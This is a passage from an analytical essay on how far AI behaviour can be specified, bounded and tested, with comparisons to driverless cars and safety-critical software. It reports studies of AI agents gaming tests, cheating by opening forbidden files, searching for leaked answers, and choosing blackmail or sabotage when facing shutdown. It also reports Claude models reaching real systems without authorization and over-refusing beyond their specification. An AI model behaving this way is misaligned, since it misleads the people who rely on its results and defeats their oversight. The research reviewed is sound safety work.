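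In either case, the test results are misleading for someone who relies on the software. The difference matters more for predicting what happens next, because better models should leave less work unfinished but may also become better at gaming the tests.

A high hidden score can also mislead. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives models simple text-based worlds with a visible score and a hidden safety score, much as *SpecBench* hides its second set of tests. In a world designed to test whether an agent lets people interrupt it, models earned high safety scores because they had misunderstood the world.

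### Settings where honest work scores badly

To separate gaming from incompetence, researchers can build tasks in which a high score requires something the user would not want, so that a model that merely fails at its work does not count as gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight such settings. In one, a model must complete several short tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The checking program tests only the answer's format, so the model can score well by inventing a summary of an article it has never seen. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In a third, a customer-service model can share the link to its rating page less often with angry customers than with happy ones. Two others are programming problems in which one test expects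 a wrong answer.

All the leading models they tested gamed at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers compared four openly available models before and after reasoning training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to work through problems step by step. Gaming increased in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent, so a model that had gamed in 10 percent of cases would now do so in 13 to 27 percent. The average rise was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others, as we would expect if models learn to game in the kind of task they train on. But some of the rise also reflects skill, since a few of the models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to game them before reasoning training.

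Simple changes to the instructions helped. When the researchers told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in the programming ones. This approach depends on knowing the exploit in advance, and as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out, developers usually don't know the full range of exploits in real use. Telling models to skip any task they could not solve cut invented answers to the missing task to below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. This instruction resembles a safe state, because it gives the model an acceptable way to stop.

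Newer models still look for shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight coding models 20 difficult repairs from three large open-source projects. The real fixes had already been published, but the test environment had no copy of them and no internet connection. Nearly every model searched for the answer in at least some tasks, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments where answers had leaked, but did not train any models to test the explanation. Gui also had to judge which searches were suspicious, and acknowledges that in one task, looking through the installed software was a normal part of the repair. This was the only listed behaviour that appeared in Claude Opus 4.8, the study's baseline.

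Phan and colleagues say of earlier studies that an ordinary customer might also be pleased if an agent found a published fix. In their own benchmark, they try to make clear when independent work is expected. In one task, an agent in a competition has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, while a file in its workspace gives the location. The agent is cheating if it opens the file, not if it merely notices it. The prompt does not forbid opening the file, just as an interviewer does not list every way a candidate might cheat.

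Averaged over ten kinds of task, the cheating rate ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. Reminders to work independently or not to cheat could reduce the rate substantially, but not reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. The rates depend partly on how the benchmark identifies cheating, and in some settings another AI model judges this from a record of the agent's work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) criticises the field for relying heavily on such judges. Phan and colleagues warn that a low cheating rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

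The four main studies tested different models and counted different things, so their rates cannot be compared directly.

| Study | Models tested | What the study counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 | Gap between visible and hidden test scores |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, May 2026 | Leading models including Grok 4, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, plus four pairs from DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo | High scores earned by unintended actions |
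| Phan and colleagues, September 2026 | Nine agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 | Attempts to use forbidden help, and shifts toward the user's view |
| Gui, November 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and its Flash version, Kimi K2.7 Code and K3, MiMo V2.6 Flash, MiniMax M2.7 and M3.1 Flash, with Claude Opus 4.8 as baseline | Searches for an existing answer |

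Uuk and colleagues reviewed research on models released up to mid-2025 and judged reward hacking only "weakly plausible", based on two studies in which gaming was infrequent and the conditions were artificial. The 2026 results make the case for gaming much stronger, although researchers still planted the opportunities in most of these studies. Some evidence also comes from outside planned experiments. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

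### Rules in ordinary language

Since measures leave so much out, developers also write down how they want a model to behave in general. OpenAI calls its document a model specification, Anthropic calls its own a constitution, and both companies use them in training. These documents cover far more situations than a test suite can, but somebody has to decide what their words require in each case.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations where such documents don't settle how a model should behave. They had AI models write more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. Writing it would satisfy the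 user's request but could mislead the board.

The researchers collected answers from twelve models, five each from OpenAI and Anthropic and one each from Google and xAI. They scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. In more than 70,000 cases, most of the models diverged substantially.

They then checked the five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's own specification. Three AI judges decided each case by majority vote, and an answer failed if they found a violation or could not tell whether it complied. All five models failed on 1.1 percent of requests in a random sample and 5.1 percent in a sample where the models disagreed strongly. At least one model failed on 24 percent of requests in the random sample and 82 percent in the high-disagreement sample. In a separate comparison, all five failed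 on 0.7 percent of the requests that produced the least disagreement and 9.7 percent of those that produced the most.

When five different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts between an instruction to assume that users have good intentions and restrictions on potentially harmful information. If someone who may be a researcher asks a risky question, answering breaks the restriction and refusing breaks the instruction. Other rules were too vague. Under the specification, models should take an objective point of view, but it is hard to say what that would be on whether a firm should charge different prices in richer and poorer regions. In other cases the rules did not distinguish good answers from poor ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the models refused, which complied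 with the specification, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself.

The judges often disagreed, with any two reaching the same verdict on between 68 and 77 percent of the answers. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Inspectors reading a boiler's pressure gauge would hardly ever disagree like this. In hard cases, these documents are often less precise than an engineer's specification.

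The requests were designed to be difficult, so conflicts should be much rarer in ordinary use. When all five models fail, the cause can also be their shared training rather than a fault in the rules. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, although the specification says models should be willing to present any point of view. Zhang and colleagues see this as a conflict with the rules on factual accuracy, but the models may have learned to be more cautious than the specification requires.

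Even a clear ranking of values does not reliably determine a model's choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, then gave them dilemmas that required them to act on those values. They also repeated the dilemmas with each model's own ranking in the prompt. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to the ranking, and Claude models' choices moved further from it. An earlier study they cite found an improvement of about 23 percent with three values but only 4 percent with six. This is worrying for general systems, which need many values because they face many kinds of situation. But Mahajan and colleagues also found that the match between stated values and choices depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions, so it is an uncertain measure of what the models would do in practice.

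### Do trained principles carry over?

A written principle is more useful if training can make a model apply it in situations its developers never considered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had behaved badly. In one, an AI system learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of the engineer's affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the others, the system could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22 percent of cases on average.

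The researchers first trained the model on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas. After about 10,000 examples, the rate had fallen only to 15 percent. They then changed the examples so that the model also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. The actions in the two sets were equally good, so the explanations seem to have caused the further drop.

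In a third set of examples, much less like the test, a person facing a dilemma asked Claude for advice, and Claude replied in line with its constitution. These examples worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times as large. They also gave the best result on a broader automated audit, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas had improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Training directly on a test can therefore make the test less useful as a warning of wider problems.

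Before training on the advice, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices returned to 19 percent, close to the original rate. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

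These results are encouraging for written principles because they show that a model can apply what it learned in one kind of situation to a very different one. But Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game a training task that rewards gaming. They are also Anthropic researchers, and they worked mainly with two older, smaller Claude models and tested a limited number of scenarios.

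A more recent assessment from the same company, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The interpretability team studies models' internal workings, partly to anticipate how training will affect their behaviour. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training carries over and some does not, and it is hard to know in advance which will. Engineers can use physics to work out how far the result of a boiler's pressure test extends, but nobody has a comparable theory for trained principles, so developers have to measure case by case.

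### Understanding the task and being rewarded for something else

More capable models are often better at working out what people want. Stronger models have smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, which is evidence for this. This is an advantage over older software, which cannot fill in what its instructions omit. If misunderstanding were the only problem, specifications could become less precise as models improved.

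A model can understand what is wanted and still not do it. In one *CheatBench* run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein to show a manager its abilities. After several failed designs, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look at or copy the work, and opened the file in its next step. A clearer specification would not have helped, because the model had already stated the rule correctly. Phan and colleagues also found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they discovered the opportunity. That does not prove that capability causes cheating, since newer models were also trained differently, and Claude Opus 5.5, a very capable recent model, had the lowest cheating rate in the study.

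More search can widen the gap even when the model stays the same. *SpecBench*, by Zhao and colleagues, includes an earlier experiment in which agents repeatedly revised programs for graphics chips to make them run faster. The agents saw only the speed of each program in isolation, while the researchers also measured whether it sped up a complete workload. The success rate on the visible measure was 26 percentage points higher than on the hidden one after 10 steps, and 58 points higher after 100. Some of these failures may have been honest mistakes, but the additional search clearly improved the visible measure more than the result people wanted.

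Complexity alone can make a measure incomplete, so generality does not explain all of this. A compiler has one job and a detailed written standard, yet its tests still left out invalid programs. Engineers can find such an omission by comparing the tests with the standard, then add the missing tests. A general-purpose model has no such standard, only principles that competent judges interpret differently.

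Specifications remain strong for tasks whose results people can state exactly and check, such as proving a theorem. They are also stronger when developers know which shortcuts to forbid and give the model an acceptable way to report that it cannot finish. Developers can meet these conditions much more easily for a particular task than for every task a customer might bring.

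## Can the range of inputs and tasks still be bounded?

Engineers can keep a specification usable by writing an operating domain, which limits the conditions a machine has to handle. For a boiler, this is a short list of pressures, temperatures and loads. An operating domain for a self-driving car in a city is much harder to write, but driverless taxis are the best evidence that a learned system can work safely within such limits.

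### The domain of a driverless car

The car industry uses the term "operational design domain" for the places, roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which the automation should work. A simple one might allow driving on mapped streets inside a city boundary, with speed limits up to 45 miles an hour, at any time of day, in dry weather or rain but not snow.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, divide a domain into a list of parameters with their ranges and a description of how the parameters limit one another. The list is not enough by itself, because two conditions may be acceptable separately but not together. For example, a car travelling at speed *v* that takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate *a* needs this distance to stop:

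distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

A car travelling at 45 miles an hour (20 metres per second), with one second to react, needs 60 metres to stop on a dry road if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If it brakes at only 3 on a wet road, it needs 87. Fog that cuts visibility to 70 metres is therefore inside the domain on a dry road, but on a wet road only if the car slows down.

Testers use the domain to decide what to cover. They can skip snow if the domain excludes it, but if it includes wet roads and fog, they need to test the two together. The car's software also uses the domain to detect when conditions are about to leave it. A car with a person at the wheel can then hand over control. A driverless taxi has to reach a safe state by itself, usually by pulling over and stopping.

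### How safe the cars are inside it

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, publishes the latest comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95 percent less frequent, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Because there were so few of these crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 percent, by the usual calculation for rare events. The same calculation gives a narrower range for injury crashes, about 79 to 85 percent, because there were far more of them.

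These percentages depend on choosing the right human drivers for comparison. The human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses for San Francisco is more than three times the one it uses for Phoenix, so the wrong mix of streets would make the comparison misleading. Waymo therefore weights the human rates by where its own cars drive.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by another method (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). They read the crash reports that companies must send to the US road safety regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas,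 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The study still relies on Waymo for the mileage, because no national rule requires companies to report it.

Both comparisons apply only inside the domain. They leave out freeways, and Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) say the cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance. Even on ordinary streets the comparison is imperfect, because nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human ones, and nobody has the mileage figures to correct for this. It is also too early to compare deaths, because at the human rate in their data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and one or two more or fewer would change the result considerably.

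Waymo's record also does not apply to other companies. Cruise, a rival, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

Within these limits, the evidence is strong and has remained so as the domain has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. Waymo has since driven 38 times as far and added cities, and the reduction is about the same. A learned system can evidently handle a wide range of inputs if its makers widen the range in steps and measure the results.

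### When the streets change

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped in the road, some at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that this is right. That day the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

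A single dark traffic light was therefore inside the domain. The problem was the number of cars sending queries about dark lights at the same time, which depends on the whole fleet and would not appear in a list of conditions for one car.

The cars' handling of school buses is a different kind of failure. By early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that school year when Waymo cars illegally passed a bus that had stopped for children. School buses are an ordinary part of city traffic, so the cars were behaving wrongly within their domain. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, which would have narrowed the domain by time of day. Waymo kept the service running and recalled the software to correct the behavior. The district's request was feasible because the domain was defined by streets and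 hours. The hours to exclude were easy to specify, and Waymo could have enforced the limit by not sending out cars.

### Drawing the boundary from data

People who write a domain by hand will miss some conditions and even more of the ways in which they interact. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose to derive the boundary from records of operation instead. Engineers supply a set of recorded conditions that they accept as part of the domain. The method places a bell-shaped curve over each one, with a height of 1 at the recorded point and falling towards 0 further away. If the curves have heights *α*₁, *α*₂ and so on at a new condition, its overall score is:

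*α* = 1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…

The condition is inside the domain if *α* reaches a set threshold. Suppose an aircraft's records contain crosswinds of 4 and 6 metres per second, and each curve has a standard deviation of 1. At 5 metres per second, both curves have a height of 0.61, so the score is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or 0.85. At 8 metres per second, the score is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the 5-metre-per-second wind is inside the domain and the 8-metre-per-second wind is outside. If engineers also have examples of conditions that do not belong in the domain, the method shrinks the nearby curves until all of those examples fall outside it.

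The resulting boundary can follow an irregular shape, whereas the tightest convex outline around the data may enclose dangerous combinations that nobody has recorded. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on a case from aviation. It suits systems whose conditions are continuous quantities, such as altitude or speed, but somebody still has to choose the quantities. San Francisco's power cut would have counted as outside such a domain only if an engineer had chosen to record how many traffic lights were dark or how long the remote staff took to reply.

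Testers also need to know how often each condition occurs where the system will be used. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86 percent. Both figures are correct for their samples, but in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy should be 90.7 percent.

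Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the domain. For an automatic train, engineers estimate how often each kind of weather, track and signal occurs, and describe dependencies such as summer being warmer than winter. Algorithms combine these into a probability model, from which testers draw representative cases. The paper focuses on recognition systems, such as those that detect obstacles on a railway line, though Wiesbrock thinks the ideas apply more widely.

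This approach would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Its developer could estimate the mix of tasks from past use, but the mix depends partly on the model's abilities. Customers bring more legal work to a model once it becomes good at law, whereas making trains better at detecting obstacles in rain does not make rain more common.

### A boundary around any text

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without a stated domain, because it has too many possible applications, and therefore too many risks. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose. She thinks requiring evaluators to first test a general model on every conceivable task would be unproductive.

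She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, organised under five headings: the application (such as health or law), the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics (such as race or age), and the assets at stake. Assessors choose an application, look for hazards under each of the other headings, and rate each hazard by its likelihood and severity. In one of her examples, a program that looks for skin cancer was trained on data that underrepresent some groups, so it may miss cancers in patients who are not white. The developer then adds a safeguard, and the assessors rate the hazard again.

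This is a lot of work, but it is finite. Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 applications, 8 main roles for people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset. For one application, the last three lists give 8 × 19 × 7 = 1,064 combinations, most of which would not need a separate entry. The ratings are a bigger gap, because Khlaaf does not settle how to estimate the likelihood of a failure in a learned system.

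Her headings describe who uses a model, for what, and what they could lose, but unlike a car's domain, they do not settle which inputs are inside the boundary. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes could accept only English text of fewer than 5,000 words, which a simple program can check. But a note that meets both limits may still be dangerously ambiguous.

The hospital could also insist that the text be a clinical note. To enforce that, it would probably need a second model to classify each text, and that model would make its own mistakes. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their comparison for a similar reason, since a detector would need its own operating domain. The hospital could instead accept only text that resembles the model's training data. That works for a narrow system, but a general-purpose model has learned from so many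 kinds of text that the rule would exclude very little.

Text inputs are hard to bound more because nobody has a useful way to order them than because there are so many. A car can also meet infinitely many combinations of speed and visibility, but these quantities have an order, as a boiler's pressure does, so a car that can stop in time from 45 miles an hour can also do so from 44. With text, a small change can matter a great deal. Adding the word "not" to a doctor's instruction reverses its meaning. If an agent reads web pages or email, there is a further problem because strangers write some of its inputs.

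Khlaaf's proposal is still useful to the hospital. Once the hospital has named a use, it can work out what a harmful summary would look like and whom it would hurt, and it can collect a representative sample of real notes, much as Wiesbrock recommends. The domain then serves its first purpose, showing testers what to cover. It is much less useful for helping the software recognise when to stop, so the hospital would have to rely more on other measures, such as restricting what the model may output.

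### Intended purpose in law

Legislators faced the same problem when they wrote the European Union's AI Act (2024). The law grades the risk of most systems by their intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. For example, software for choosing between job applicants is normally high-risk, while software that recommends films usually is not. This method depends on each system having an identifiable purpose.

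A general-purpose model could do both jobs. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no separate rules for such models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. Under the final law, developers must document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce what the law calls systemic risks. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Legislators thus replaced purpose with a rough measure of capability in the rules for the model itself, but purpose matters again when a company builds the model into a product for a particular use.

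The voluntary *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) also asks developers to identify a model's reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses. A boiler designer has a similar duty but starts from a few physical quantities, whereas the model's developer has to imagine what millions of people might ask for.

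### Evidence that does not transfer

Police forces used AI for narrow tasks long before general-purpose models arrived. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that the evidence on AI safety in policing comes from single-task tools, such as those that match two photographs of a face or estimate whether someone will reoffend. To build such a tool, a developer must define the task, collect examples with known answers and measure the errors. The developer can then compare error rates between ethnic groups. Because the task stays the same, a study of face matching in one force is also somewhat useful to another.

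None of this made narrow tools safe, and Relins and Birks acknowledge that several had serious failings, but researchers could find and measure them. A general-purpose model that summarises witness statements has no equally clear standard of correctness. Its summary can mislead by leaving out an important fact, even if every sentence is true. Relins and Birks conclude that findings from one use transfer poorly to the next, so each police force has to produce its own evidence after it has started using the system.

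They also reject the idea that a specialised interface turns a general model into a narrow tool. If a general model performs any step in a chain of processing, they would treat the whole chain as general-purpose.

Relins and Birks present an argument without a new experiment, and they overstate parts of it. A police force could take 500 burglary statements, have experienced officers list the facts that matter in each, and count how many the model leaves out. The officers would disagree about some facts, but the results would still be useful, including to another force with similar statements. Relins and Birks are more convincing when they say that nobody is required to do this testing. The developer of a face-matching tool has to define its task, whereas an officer can start using a general model for a new task by typing a request.

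### Why anyone would stay inside

A domain can therefore fail even when its description is clear. Suppose a police force approves a model only for routine summaries of incident reports. Relins and Birks point out that a supervisor may use such a summary, which looks like a minor convenience, to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The model is still doing the approved task, but its output affects a decision that the force may not have considered when it approved the model. An officer might then go beyond the approved task and ask the model to rank incoming reports by urgency. The model will probably produce a plausible ranking and save the officer some time.

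A narrow tool makes this kind of drift difficult. Nobody needs a rule against using a face-matching program to rank incident reports, because it can't rank them. A general model lacks that built-in limit, so a rule or additional software has to provide one.

Commercial incentives also differ. Waymo wants to expand its domain, but it has to spend money on each new city before it carries any passengers there, and a serious crash could cost it far more. It also controls every vehicle and can refuse trips to places it does not serve. The seller of a general-purpose model usually earns more when customers find new uses, and much of the harm from a bad use may fall on others. Even a developer that wants to enforce a boundary can fail to do so, as when Anthropic's supposedly isolated test environments turned out to be connected to the internet.

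The two problems need different remedies. Better methods of description, such as those of Christensen and colleagues or Wiesbrock, don't give users a reason to stay inside the boundary. Relins and Birks propose external limits to supply that reason. They recommend that police forces use narrow tools wherever practical and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have methods and evidence for particular police tasks. An independent body would decide when to resume. This plan is more hopeful than the rest of their argument because it assumes that someone can describe at least some police tasks well enough to test a general model on them.

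## How much of the behaviour can be tested?

A police force that approves a general model for one task, such as summarising burglary statements, still has to find out how often the model gets it wrong, but it can't test every possible statement. A device with ten on/off inputs has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, which a computer can check in a moment. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible texts of 100 tokens (about 75 English words). A computer that had checked a billion texts every second since the beginning of the universe would have checked fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

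Most of those texts are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves too many to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ texts would remain. Narrow programs have the same problem on a smaller scale. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many to try. But a tester who understands addition knows which cases are most likely to go wrong, such as sums too large for the program to store. Testers of a language model have no comparable theory of where it is likely to fail, so they test a sample of inputs and use statistics to estimate how the model will behave on the rest.

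### What a clean test shows

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability *p*, and one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance of no failures in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To see what a clean result rules out, we can ask which value of *p* would give such a result only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

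*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 percent. With 300 such tests, for example, the tester can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent.

If a system passes a million tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 in a million. If people use the system a billion times a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number might also be zero, and the tests can't distinguish between the two. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests, which is three days' worth of use. More generally, *n* clean tests followed by *N* uses allow up to about 3*N*/*n* failures, so a developer who wants to rule out more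 than one failure needs three times as many clean tests as there will be uses.

The calculation also assumes that testers draw their inputs from the same mix as real use and recognise failures. Both are hard to ensure for a general-purpose model.

### A million years of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software whose failure could kill people. Builders of such systems typically aimed for a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. At 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testing several copies at once divides the expected time until the first failure by the number of copies.

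| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short for a reliable answer, because one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. By the rule above, engineers would need about three times as long, without a failure, to show with 95 percent confidence from tests alone that a system meets the target. Butler and Finelli add that such systems usually cost too much to make more than ten copies.

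Testers normally fix each bug they find, so the failure rate falls, and a model of this trend might let them predict the final rate without observing it. Butler and Finelli tried this with results from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, each fix cut the failure rate by a factor of about four on average. If such a program runs ten times a second, it can fail on no more than 1 input in about 360 trillion to meet the target. On this trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate. By then the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

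The obstacle is smaller when a system works slowly but engineers can test it quickly. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time at the same target falls to 1.3 years. AI developers partly share this advantage because they can run thousands of copies of a model in a data centre, and a chatbot doesn't have to respond ten times a second. But Butler and Finelli warn that testers also have to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. If a lawyer needs an hour to check a draft contract, checking a million would take 500 lawyers a year.

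Testing alone therefore couldn't establish the safety of even narrow life-critical software. Its safety also had to rest on simplicity and proof, as in Ontario Hydro's shutdown program, or on a disciplined development process like the FAA's. Some designers also ran several separately written versions of a program, although Butler and Finelli doubt that such versions fail independently. Developers of general-purpose models depend on testing more than the builders of flight software did, because these models are far from simple and developers can't trace each part back to a written requirement.

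### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A count of failures doesn't show how close the passed tests came to failing. An engineer can measure the strain in a boiler's wall to learn how close it came to bursting, even if it held. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar measurement for language models. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query may produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. The probability of the harmful answer is a risk score for that query, and testers can estimate it even if the model refuses on the first attempt.

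The method forecasts the highest risk score among the many queries the model will receive in use. Testers first calculate the probability *p* for each query in a small test set. They convert it to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities. They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of *S*, the fraction of queries that score higher. These points often lie close to a straight line:

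log *S* = *aψ* + *b*

The testers extend the line until *S* is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries they expect the system to receive in use, and read off the score at that point.

A straight line on this scale means that if each probability is written as 10⁻ᵏ, *k* shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest probability is one in a thousand (*k* = 3), and the tenth-highest, which represents the worst query in 100, is one in a million (*k* = 6). So *k* halves when the number of queries grows from 100 to 1,000. If the line continues, *k* will be 1.5 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of about 3 percent, and 0.75 for the worst in 100,000, or about 18 percent. A developer who had taken only one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

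Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima such as floods and record temperatures, gives a reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and one of these gives a straight line on this plot. The theory does not guarantee that a particular model will follow that pattern, so Jones and colleagues had to check.

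Researchers generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used small sets of queries to forecast the highest risk in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent across all the models and test sizes they tried. Forecasts that are too low matter more than those that are too high, because they make a developer too confident. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

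The method also worked for queries that were not attacks. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those a company might use to turn a model into a sales or health assistant. They forecast how high the probability of the model choosing a harmful option, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question would get under any of these sets. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do as an agent.

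A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is poor by an engineer's standards, but a developer can still use it to judge whether to expect one harmful answer or thousands. The range of the forecasts is a bigger concern. The largest covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a widely used model may receive a million times as many. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas in real use attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and customers find new uses as models improve.

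### The same question asked ten thousand times

For most of these forecasts, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick but misses every other way of giving the same information. Testers can estimate the probability of any harmful answer by asking the same question repeatedly, but this is slow when such answers are rare.

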